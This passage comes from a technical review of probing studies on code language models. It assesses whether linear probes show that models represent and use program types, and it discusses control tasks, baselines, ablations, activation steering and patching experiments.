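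A linear probe reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It computes a weighted sum, which can't combine cues in complicated ways but can still add up separate scores for a quotation mark, a bracket and a call to `len`.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn on its own. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word of an English text to one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random category. If "dog" was assigned the verb category, every "dog" in the training and test data was labeled a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only predict them by recognizing the word and memorizing its label.

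A probe that memorizes perfectly would be right on every test word that also occurred in the training data. Hewitt and Liang tested how close two kinds of probe came on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear probe is far better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe memorized a good deal. Either probe could have relied on memorized words in the real task, though these results don't prove that either did.

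The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there. Similarly, the layers with the highest accuracy in TypeProbe may just be the ones where a literal is easiest to detect.

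### Random labels in TypeProbe

Gorgone and Carcassi drew a new random label for every example instead of fixing one for each word, so two programs that both contain the literal `5` can have different control labels. A probe may memorize some labels from its training programs, but they don't help it on the test programs. With eight equally common types, any probe would be right about 12.5% of the time on the test programs.

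TypeProbe's selectivity for types is therefore accuracy minus a constant. Subtracting the constant accounts for guessing, but not for what the probe could learn by itself. A probe that worked entirely as a lookup table for brackets and function names would get the same selectivity as an equally accurate probe that read types the model had inferred. The control can still reveal some errors, such as examples that appear in both the training and test data.

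*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control, shuffling the labels across sequences. The control probes for one of its tasks scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs. It omits the rule that each word keeps its label, without which the control no longer measures memorization.

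Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that they changed the method, but they consider their version a reasonable approximation because they randomized names and literals separately for each example. This guards well against memorized names. However, brackets, quotation marks, operators and functions such as `len` recur across the programs and relate to types in regular ways. A probe could learn which types go with them, and the control doesn't test for this.

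Hewitt and Liang's control would need changes to work here. TypeProbe's probes always read the final marker, so assigning each token a fixed label would give every program the same label. The label has to depend on something that varies between programs and that a probe might use.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes such a control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved any advantage from knowing the position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average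 AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

An equivalent control task for TypeProbe's argument type would assign a fixed random label to each form of literal. But if each type has its own form, as in the published examples, this is almost the real task with the labels rearranged, so a probe should learn both about equally well. Selectivity would then be close to zero even if the model did represent types. No control task can separate the two explanations while form and type always coincide, so the test would need programs where they differ, such as `n = 7 / 2`.

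Even a well-built control can be hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses prompts to read linguistic properties from a model. The method scored 74.48% on the control task for grammatical categories, which uses random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, because hidden states contain information about which word the model has read, and this also helps with the control task.

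### Baselines that TypeProbe lacks

Three other comparisons would be more informative than random labels:

| Baseline | What it would measure | In TypeProbe |
|---|---|---|
| A model with random weights | How well a probe can do before the model has learned anything | Not reported |
| The earliest layers | How well it can do after little processing | Plotted, but not used as a baseline |
| A classifier on the program text | How easily the labels follow from surface cues | Not reported |

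Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo that kept the trained word vectors but passed them through untrained layers, which had learned nothing about context. A linear probe for grammatical categories still reached 96.3% accuracy, less than a point below its accuracy on the first trained layer. An accuracy of 97% was therefore weak evidence that the trained layers had learned grammar. The difference was larger when the probe had to predict which other word in the sentence a word depends on (79.9% with the untrained layers, 89.7% with the first trained layer).

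The argument type in TypeProbe is more like the first task, since a single literal can determine it. The result type is more like the second, because it depends on how the call relates to the functions. An untrained model might therefore nearly match the trained models on argument type but do much worse than they do on result type. If so, the 53% to 57% accuracy on result type would be better evidence of what the trained models had learned than the 97% on argument type.

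The early layers provide a related baseline. The final marker is the same token in every program, so its initial vector contains almost no information about the program. The first layer's attention can add a weighted average of information from all the tokens. A linear probe on this average would work much like a classifier that counts words. Gorgone and Carcassi plot the scores for all layers but discuss only the peaks and the late layers. A rise in scores from the early to the middle layers wouldn't settle the question, because a model may need several layers just to copy information about a literal to the marker.

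The text classifier could identify the argument type just by checking the form of the literal after `n = `. When every program has such a line, this rule would always be right. The models may still represent types, but 97% accuracy can't show that they do, because a few lines of code would be more accurate.

The result type would be a more useful comparison. A classifier that counts tokens could detect that a program contains `len` and `+ 1` without identifying which function the call needs. If these tokens revealed both return types, the classifier could pick one of the two and be right about as often as the probes are. If it did match the probes, the hidden states would have given the probe no advantage over the text. If it reached only 30%, the models would have contributed a good deal, at least by putting the information into a form that a linear probe can use.

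### An English model as a baseline

Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, compared code models with a model that had learned from English text. They trained linear probes for 15 properties of Java code on eight code models and on BERT, which its developers had trained on books and Wikipedia. The models are small and old by current standards, but the comparison is still useful as an example of a baseline. Here are five of the tasks:

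| What the probe predicts | Guessing | BERT | Best code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of a keyword, operator or symbol | 10% | 54.0% | 79.2% |
| Whether a data type is misspelled | 50% | 89.9% | 95.9% |
| Whether two neighboring tokens are swapped | 50% | 51.4% | 71.2% |
| Whether a similar keyword has replaced the right one | 50% | 61.5% | 65.0% |
| Complexity of a method's control flow | 10% | 34.6% | 39.5% |

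BERT reaches 89.9% accuracy on misspelled data types, so most of the 95.9% reached with a code model must come from something that doesn't require training on code, such as detecting that `flaot` is an unusual string. The 95.9% is therefore not strong evidence that code models encode Java's types.

The fourth task is closer to type checking because it includes cases in which `int` has replaced `double`. The best code model beat BERT by only 3.5 points on it, and five of the eight did worse than BERT. Karmakar and Robbes attribute BERT's strong results on structural tasks, such as the last one in the table, to the weakness of the code models rather than to BERT's ability.

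For CodeLlama, researchers could make an even closer comparison by running the same probes on Llama 2 7B, the model Meta built it from. This would show how much the additional training on code improved the scores, but not what a model with no training on code can do, since Llama 2 had seen some code too.

INSPECT also shows why a peak in the middle layers is ambiguous. Its probes for a keyword's category read the hidden state of the keyword itself, and they worked best at the first layer. TypeProbe's probes read a different token from the one that reveals the type, so the model first has to move the information between tokens. Their peak in the middle layers could therefore reflect the number of layers this takes, even if the model only passes on surface cues.

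The amount of training data a probe needs also suggests how much the probe contributes. When Karmakar and Robbes used 10,000 examples per task instead of 1,000, accuracy rose by almost 5 points on average. They conclude that the information isn't very easy to access. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of access by how briefly one could communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This measure reflects the effort of learning the labels as well as the final accuracy. Gorgone and Carcassi trained on about 60,000 programs at a time and don't report scores for smaller sets. If their result-type probes needed only a few hundred programs to reach full accuracy, the probes would have had less opportunity to learn typing rules themselves.

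### Removing the effect of prompt length

Researchers can also remove a known surface cue from the hidden states and train the probe on what remains. Di Cicco (2026) did this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* for a probe that predicts whether a model is about to write correct code. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, received 444 programming problems. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and its AUC was 0.881.

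Longer prompts may describe harder problems, so the probe could have been detecting length. A classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt reached 0.657, and three kinds of nonlinear classifier did no better. To remove this cue, Di Cicco took each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state and used the training problems to fit a straight line that predicts the entry from the prompt's length. He then subtracted the prediction:

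adjusted entry = entry − (a + b × length).

A probe trained on the adjusted hidden states still reached 0.842. It kept about 90% of the original signal above the 0.5 that guessing gives, so length explains only a small part of the result. The method removes only linear effects of length, though, and leaves all other surface cues in place. For example, the wording of a problem could reveal its difficulty, and Di Cicco didn't compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words. The study covers only one model.

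The same adjustment could be useful in TypeProbe. A list such as `["a", "b"]` takes more tokens than a single value, so a probe might distinguish lists from base types partly by the program's length. But the adjustment can't remove the form of the literal without also removing the type, because the two occur together in the data. For this method to work, the cue has to vary independently of the label, as it does for control tasks.

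### Models at different stages of training

Besides probing an untrained model, researchers can probe a model at intermediate stages of training. Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern (2025) did this in a post for dmodel, an organization that studies how language models represent properties of programs. They looked at nullability, which is whether a variable may contain no value, written `None` in Python. Nullability is closely related to types, because a type checker has to treat "int" and "int or `None`" differently.

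Tondwalkar and Sanchez-Stern first tested how well models of various sizes, saved at different points in training, completed 15 short programs. The models learned to handle nullability within a small part of a program before they could follow it across the whole program. The researchers then extracted an internal representation of nullability and found that it developed as model size and training time increased.

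The checkpoints provide a better control than random labels. The architecture, the test programs and the size of the hidden states stay the same across checkpoints. If the same kind of probe does much better on a later checkpoint, the improvement must come from what the model learned in between. Comparing models of different sizes is a weaker control because larger models usually have larger hidden states, which give the probe more weights.

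A type probe may score higher at later checkpoints because the model has become better at carrying literals forward, even if the model never infers a type. It would help to check whether the probe's scores rise together with the model's own ability to complete typed function calls.

### Changing the rules of the language

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) made that comparison and added a control particularly well suited to programs. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a small language that moves a robot around a grid with five commands, such as `move` and `turnRight`. In the training text, each program came after five pairs of grids showing the state before and after it ran, but never the states between commands.

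In 92.4% of new cases, the trained model wrote a program that fit the five pairs. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command the model wrote. In the second half of training, the probes' scores rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

The hidden states may still contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, in which case the probe could have learned the effect of each command from its labels and worked out the robot's position itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. They point out that random labels destroy the structure of the program and so can't test this hypothesis.

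They therefore changed what the commands mean. In one version, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swapped meanings. In another, all five commands had a different effect, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward, for example. The researchers ran the model's programs again under the new rules to get new labels, and trained new probes on the same hidden states as before. If those states held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new rules as easily as the real ones. The scores below combine the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles:

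| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Nonlinear, 1 layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Nonlinear, 2 layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes scored higher with the real rules than with the changed ones. The model had learned only the real rules, so the difference is evidence that its hidden states contain more than a list of commands. But the scores under the changed rules are also high, perhaps partly because the real and changed positions are related and some answers are easy to guess. Even so, not all of the raw score of 63.2 can be evidence of what the model represents.

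The control also exposed a misleading result from early in training. For a while, the model wrote very repetitive programs, and at one point it answered every request with the same nine commands. The probes could then score well by learning what a few programs do. They scored about equally well under the changed rules, so their high scores were not evidence of what the model had learned.

Researchers could do the same for TypeProbe's result type by inventing typing rules in which `len` returns a str and `str` returns an int, relabeling the programs and retraining the probe on the same hidden states. The new rules must do more than swap two type names throughout, because a linear probe could handle that by swapping two rows of its weights. In this example, `x + 1` would still return an int for an int argument, so some programs that used to share a result type would now have different ones.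 If the probe learned the real rules much better than several sets of invented rules, that would suggest the models had done part of the inference.

### What a linear probe may miss

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* that probing studies can also go wrong by assuming that models encode information linearly. They examined models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python programs. Without training a classifier, they sorted the models' hidden states into clusters that each contain one label. If the encoding is linear, the number of clusters should equal the number of labels.

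Researchers in one study usually found more clusters than labels and concluded that the encoding is nonlinear and that a simple probe isn't sufficient. Their results are more mixed than that. One test was to predict how far apart a keyword and a name are in the syntax tree, with five possible distances. Four of the eight models reported formed exactly five clusters, which indicates a linear encoding by the study's criterion.

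Anand and colleagues also found that hidden states don't distinguish well between "identifier types". The term refers to the role of a name, such as a function's name or a parameter, and not to data types like int or str, so the finding doesn't contradict TypeProbe. At the last layer, accuracy in the distance test was 64% to 82% for the shortest distance, which includes function names, but only 51% to 65% for the distance that includes parameters with default values. Anand and colleagues say they didn't examine whether the models understand data types. They found higher accuracy, 84% to 94%, at recognizing that one variable's value comes directly from another, a relation that type inference depends on.

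The possibility of nonlinear encoding matters most for interpreting TypeProbe's low scores, because the models might represent the result type or the right function in a form that a linear probe can't read. A nonlinear probe could test this, but it could also do more of the inference itself.

In Jin and Rinard's experiments, replacing the linear probe with the 1-layer nonlinear one raised the score by 15.9 points under the real rules, 19.4 points when left and right were swapped, and 13.6 points when all commands had changed. Most of the gain seems to come from the more powerful probe, since similar gains appear for rules the model never learned. If a nonlinear probe scored higher on TypeProbe's result type, one would need to run the same comparison with invented typing rules before crediting the model.

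## Whether the model uses the type information

Even if the models themselves encode types, they may not use them when they generate code. Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that linear probes can't prove that the recovered information plays a causal role in generation, and they leave interventions on the hidden states to future work.

### Readable but idle information

A probe can succeed by reading part of a hidden state that has no effect on the output. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and both record the argument's type, with 1 for an int and −1 for a str. The later layers use only the second entry to choose between `f_a`, which takes an int, and `f_b`, which takes a str. A probe that reads only the first entry can identify the type, but changing that entry would not change the choice of function.

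| Hidden state | Probe's prediction | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), int program | int | `f_a` |
| (−1, −1), str program | str | `f_b` |
| (−1, 1), int program with the first entry changed | str | `f_a` |
| (1, −1), int program with the second entry changed | int | `f_b` |

The two entries never differ on normal programs, so the probe and the model always agree. Only changing one entry at a time shows that the model doesn't use the first one. The probe would be just as accurate if the model ignored both entries and produced random output.

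A model can hold information that doesn't affect its next token for ordinary reasons. In a transformer, later tokens can draw on a hidden state through attention, so type information at the final marker might help the model write the rest of a longer gap. Information that an early layer adds to the residual stream also stays there unless a later layer cancels it, even if the model no longer needs it.

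*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a model's use of information can depend on how it has to answer. Probes could read the direction of cause and effect from the hidden states of three models with at least 94% accuracy. The models were also nearly always right when they chose between answers labeled A and B, but they could be confidently wrong when they had to answer yes or no. A test of whether a model uses types therefore has to specify what the model must output. For example, CodeLlama might write the correct annotation for `n` and still not use that type to choose a function.

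### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy

If models use the information that probes find, one might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on tasks that need it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for English grammar on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. They then measured the models' grammatical accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. For example, after "The guests who conceal every waiter", it should give "donate" a higher probability than "donates", even though the singular "waiter" comes right before the verb.

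For each kind of probe, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a straight line across the models:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error.

| Probe | What it learns | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Distances between words in the sentence's tree | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | The same, with a more constrained probe | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | The word that each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

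R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains. Adjusting for the number of predictors can make it negative. Even for the best probe, the line explains only about 5% of the variation, and none of the three relationships is statistically significant.

The researchers also looked at 13 grammatical phenomena separately. They found a significant relationship only for anaphor agreement, which requires a word such as "herself" to match the noun it refers to, and only with two of the probes. They distrust even this result because a control probe, which learned similarities between word meanings instead of grammar, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

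A comparison within each model had a similar result. For four difficult sets of pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the one link that matters, such as the link between "guests" and "donate". For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases in three of the sets, about as often as if their successes were unrelated. If each were independently right 60% of the time, they would match in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

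Agarwal and colleagues argue that because probe scores don't predict accuracy, the question of whether models use what the probes find doesn't arise. That seems too strong. The models' overall accuracies fall in a fairly narrow range, roughly 78% to 86%. If all 32 models encoded enough grammar for the benchmark and used it, the remaining differences in accuracy could come from something else, and probe scores would still not predict them. The study does show that a good probe score can't replace measuring the model's output.

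### Three criteria for representation

In machine learning, any activation inside a network may count as a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean something stronger, which is meant to help explain why a system succeeds or fails. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions for this stronger sense into tests for language models:

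| Criterion | What it requires | Harding's test | In TypeProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The hidden states carry information about the property | A probe succeeds on new examples | Tested directly |
| Use | The system uses this information for its task | Removing the information makes the output worse in an expected way | Not tested |
| Misrepresentation | A hidden state can be wrong about the property | Correcting the information improves the output in an expected way | Not tested |

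Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a complete definition. By the first criterion, TypeProbe's evidence is strong for the argument type and weaker for the result type.

Testing for use starts with an ablation, which makes the property harder to read from the hidden state. Harding measures this with the entropy of a probe's predictions,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

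where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to type i. If it gives int 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among the other seven types, the entropy is about 0.75 bits. If it gives each of the eight types 12.5%, the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum. An ablation must raise the entropy.

Harding requires the entropy to rise for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, because no one knows in advance how those layers decode the type. In the example with two entries, setting the first entry to zero would make a probe that reads only that entry fail, but the model would go on using the second. In practice, researchers would train several probes and check them all. The ablation should also leave the predictions of probes for other properties nearly unchanged. Otherwise, the output may get worse because the ablation has damaged something else.

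The output also has to change in a way that fits the missing information. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If ablating the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, the ablation has changed the tense but kept the distinction between singular and plural. For TypeProbe, removing the argument's type should make the model less certain whether to write `a` or `b`. If the model started to write a comment instead, that would not be evidence that it had used the type.

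The third criterion matters for the programs with misleading names. Suppose a program contains `var_str = 30328` and the probe predicts str. The model's hidden state may misrepresent the int as a string, or the probe may be decoding it incorrectly. One could test this by moving the hidden state toward int and checking whether the model switches from the wrong function to the right one.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tying this framework's criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion. The first objection has some force, since a model that needs the information that a value is an int will need it for many tasks. But the yes-or-no failures in *Causal Tongue-Tie* show that a model may not use the same information in one task that it uses in another.

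### Attention heads that move declared types

Two studies have intervened on models that process types. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) looked for attention heads that carry a written type to the variable it belongs to. Attention heads are the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token it can draw on and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights.

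North and colleagues generated programs in Python, Java and Go that declare the types of their variables. They searched for attention heads that, at a variable's name, gave the largest weight to the token with its type in every example in all three languages. They found such heads in each of the models they tested, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. The same heads can therefore find a type whether it comes before the name, as in Java, or after it, as in Python.

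The researchers then trained probes to predict a variable's type from the hidden state at its name, after the layers that contain these heads. Finally, they switched the heads off by setting their output to zero, and ran the same probes again. Each cell gives the accuracy before and after this ablation:

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
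| Llama 2 7B | Python | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.35 |
| Llama 2 7B | Java | 1.00 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.75 |
| Llama 2 7B | Go | 0.95 → 0.20 | 0.97 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | Python | 1.00 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 0.45 |
| GPT-J 6B | Java | 1.00 → 0.25 | 1.00 → 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.55 |
| GPT-J 6B | Go | 1.00 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.60 | 1.00 → 0.85 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Python | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.97 → 0.50 | 0.91 → 0.56 |
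| Pythia 2.8B | Java | 0.85 → 0.28 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.85 → 0.42 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Go | 0.99 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.91 |

Before the ablation, transfer between languages is nearly perfect in Llama 2 and GPT-J and somewhat weaker in Pythia. After it, the probes trained and tested on Python lose about half their accuracy or more. North and colleagues note that the Java and Go probes still work on their own languages, and suggest that these probes can use features specific to the language's syntax instead. This fits most of the results, but not Llama 2's Go probe, which falls from 1.00 to 0.40 on Go. They also suggest that models may translate other languages into a Python-like internal form, but say this needs more investigation.

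The study helps explain how information about a written type moves from one token to another. It has limited relevance to untyped code because its programs include written types. The probes also had a hidden layer a quarter the size of their input, so their near-perfect scores don't show that a linear probe could recover the types.

The ablation does not show that the models use the types either, because North and colleagues measured its effect on the accuracy of the probes, not on the code the models wrote. In Harding's terms, they intervened on the model but tested only for information. If the ablated Llama 2 had also started to call functions with arguments of the wrong type, that would have been evidence of use.

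Even the loss of type information is uncertain, because the researchers trained the probes on hidden states from the intact model. Setting the heads to zero may have shifted the hidden states enough to make the old probes inaccurate without removing the type information. Retraining the probes after the ablation would test this. Switching off the same number of other heads would show how much of the drop is specific to the heads that move type information.

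### Steering models toward correct types

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha measured the output of five models, including CodeLlama Instruct 7B, a version of CodeLlama trained to follow instructions. They gave the models Python or TypeScript programs, each with one type annotation missing, and asked for the type.

They started with programs from GitHub for which a model predicted the right type, and then applied random edits until the prediction failed:

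| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `x: float` becomes `tmp: float` |
| Remove another annotation | `p: Point` becomes `p` |
| Rename a type defined in the program | `Point` becomes `Type0` |
| Give a built-in type a new name | `int` gets an alias |

None of these edits changes the type that belongs in the gap. In one Python program, the model correctly predicted `dict` for an argument called `config`. After the argument was renamed `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a made-up type.

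To repair such errors, Lucchetti and Guha computed a steering vector for each layer. They ran the model on hundreds of pairs of original programs p⁺ and edited programs p⁻, and recorded the hidden state A at the last token before the model writes the type. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = (1/N) Σ [A(p⁺) − A(p⁻)].

They then added v to the hidden states while the model processed other edited programs. Each test set had 100 programs that the model got wrong, so accuracy without steering was zero. On TypeScript, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the errors, depending on the model, when the programs could contain any of the edits. When the edits only renamed types, it corrected up to 80%. Steering worked best in the later middle layers, and steering five neighboring layers worked better than steering one or three.

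The edits stopped as soon as a prediction failed, so some predictions may have been only barely wrong, and almost any disturbance might have corrected them. Lucchetti and Guha tested this by adding a random vector, which did much worse than the steering vector. Showing the model two worked examples in the prompt also did worse than the steering vector in almost every case.

The vector also doesn't just make the model produce one common type. No type was the right answer more than four times in a test set, so always giving the same answer would score at most 4%. But the test sets contain only predictions the model got wrong without the vector, so the scores don't show how many correct predictions the vector would make wrong.

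Vectors computed from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python as vectors computed from Python, and vice versa. This is the paper's evidence for a shared mechanism. It is stronger than TypeProbe's transfer scores in one respect, because it concerns what the models write.

Steering was less successful at making types more precise. Sometimes a model's answer differed from the original annotation but still passed the type checker. It could be `any`, which allows every type, or `dict` instead of the more specific `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and kind of edit, steering tended to correct fewer answers where more of the original mistakes passed the type checker (r = −0.687). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that they found a way to switch on type prediction, but not a way to control how precise the types are.

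#### What the steering vector contains

TypeProbe looks for directions that distinguish one type from another, but the steering vector may not contain any such direction. Suppose the difference between an original and an edited program has two parts. One part, s, puts the model in a state where it predicts types from the evidence in the code. The other moves the hidden state from the wrong type to the right one. With three pairs, the differences might be:

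| Right type | Wrong prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| float | int | s + float − int |
| int | str | s + int − str |
| str | float | s + str − float |

In the average, the type directions cancel and only s remains. Real errors won't cancel exactly, but Lucchetti and Guha balanced the types in both the steering data and the test sets. The resulting vector could then steer the model toward predicting a type without favoring any particular one.

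The results fit this reading well, because the same vector corrected programs that needed different types. The information about which type to write must therefore have come from the model's processing of each program. This is some evidence that the models can use type information in their output. It doesn't validate TypeProbe's directions for int or str, because Lucchetti and Guha didn't test those directions or change one type into another.

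Part of the information could also come from memory. Lucchetti and Guha say that most of the models had seen the original files in training, so the vector may have helped a model recognize a familiar program despite the edits rather than infer the type. Applying the same vector to TypeProbe's newly generated programs would reduce this problem.

### Changing the type in the hidden state

A direct test would change the type that TypeProbe's probe reads and check whether the model chooses a different function. Here is a program suited to this test:

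```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1

def f_b(x):
    return x.upper()

n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

`upper` turns text into capital letters, so `f_b` needs a str, while `f_a` needs a number and is the right choice. If the model uses the direction that separates int from str, moving the hidden state from int to str should make it choose `f_b`, even though the program still contains `30328`.

The probe's weights provide a candidate for the direction. If w_int and w_str are the rows of W for the two types, the new hidden state is

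h′ = h + α(w_str − w_int),

where α sets the size of the change. If int originally leads str by m points in the probe's scores, its lead becomes

m − α‖w_str − w_int‖².

With int leading by 4 and a squared distance of 2 between the two rows, str overtakes int when α is greater than 2. This only guarantees that the probe's prediction changes. The experiment measures how the intervention affects the probabilities of `a` and `b` in the model's output.

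The probe's weights may not be the best direction for an intervention, because they were trained to separate types, not to reproduce how the hidden states differ. A second version could use the difference between the average hidden state for str arguments and the average for int arguments. This is Lucchetti and Guha's method restricted to a single pair of types, so the type directions no longer cancel in the average.

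The experiment needs controls, because a change to the hidden state could favor the letter `b` for reasons that have nothing to do with types. Swapping the two function bodies would expose this:

| Function bodies | Change to the hidden state | Choice if the model uses the type direction |
|---|---|---|
| As above | None | `a` |
| As above | int to str | `b` |
| As above | Random direction, same size | `a` |
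| Swapped | None | `b` |
| Swapped | int to str | `a` |

The random direction matters because damaging a hidden state can itself change an answer. In one *Causal Tongue-Tie* test, the control with a scrambled hidden state still scored 0.31, which the paper attributes to a mild tendency to answer yes.

#### Moving a hidden state between programs

Another option is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from the model's run on one program into its run on another. Wu and colleagues used this method to trace digits. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) used it on tasks where a model has to compute f(x) and then apply g to the result. The paper copied a hidden state from a run on g′(f(x′)) into a run on g(f(x)). If the output moves toward g(f(x′)), the second run has used the intermediate value f(x′) from the first.

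The copied state can contain more than the intermediate value. In one arithmetic task, patching mainly moved the output toward g′(f(x′)), the final answer of the run that supplied the state. In a patching experiment on types, the copied state might likewise already contain the choice of function.

The right choice of programs would distinguish the two. The state should come from a program where `n` is a str and `f_a` takes a str, so the answer is `a`. It should go into the program above, where the answer is also `a`. If the model then chooses `b`, it can't have copied the source program's answer and must have combined the imported type with the receiving program's functions.

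#### Interventions on variable roles

The newest comparable study suggests that such an intervention may not work. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) studied the roles that variables play in programs, such as adding up values or keeping the best value found so far. Its linear probes recovered these roles well, with an average AUC of about 0.91 in each of five models.

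They then tried to control the roles in programs that three of the models wrote. For most of these tests, they used directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. When they removed the direction for a role, that role often disappeared from the program, but the program rarely worked:

| Model | Cases tested | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and program passed its tests |
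|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

The rates in the last column were only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with random directions, and the uncertainty intervals for these differences all included zero. Adding a role's direction also had no clear advantage over random controls once the program had to pass its tests. Vasson and colleagues tried the probes' own directions in a smaller comparison. In ten of the eleven combinations of model and role they completed, no intervention that preserved correctness did better than leaving the model unchanged.

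TypeProbe's task should be easier to test this way. Vasson and colleagues needed the model to write a whole working program that used its variables differently. With TypeProbe, the model has to change only one letter, and the program determines in advance which letter it should be.

#### Where to intervene

If the function choice followed the type, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction for this task. A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might compare types at another token, such as the `n` in the call, and pass only the chosen function to the final marker. Changing the type at the marker would then have no effect, even though the model had used the type elsewhere. The change could also come too late if the model had finished the comparison in an earlier layer. Researchers should therefore repeat the intervention at several tokens and layers, starting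 with programs in which the model already chooses the right function.

Annotated Python and Java are the best places to start, because the probes for function choice do much better there than on untyped code. The next step would be to apply the int-to-str direction from untyped Python to annotated Python. If it changed the function choice there too, the model would be using the direction that the two kinds of code share, which a probe's ability to read it doesn't establish.
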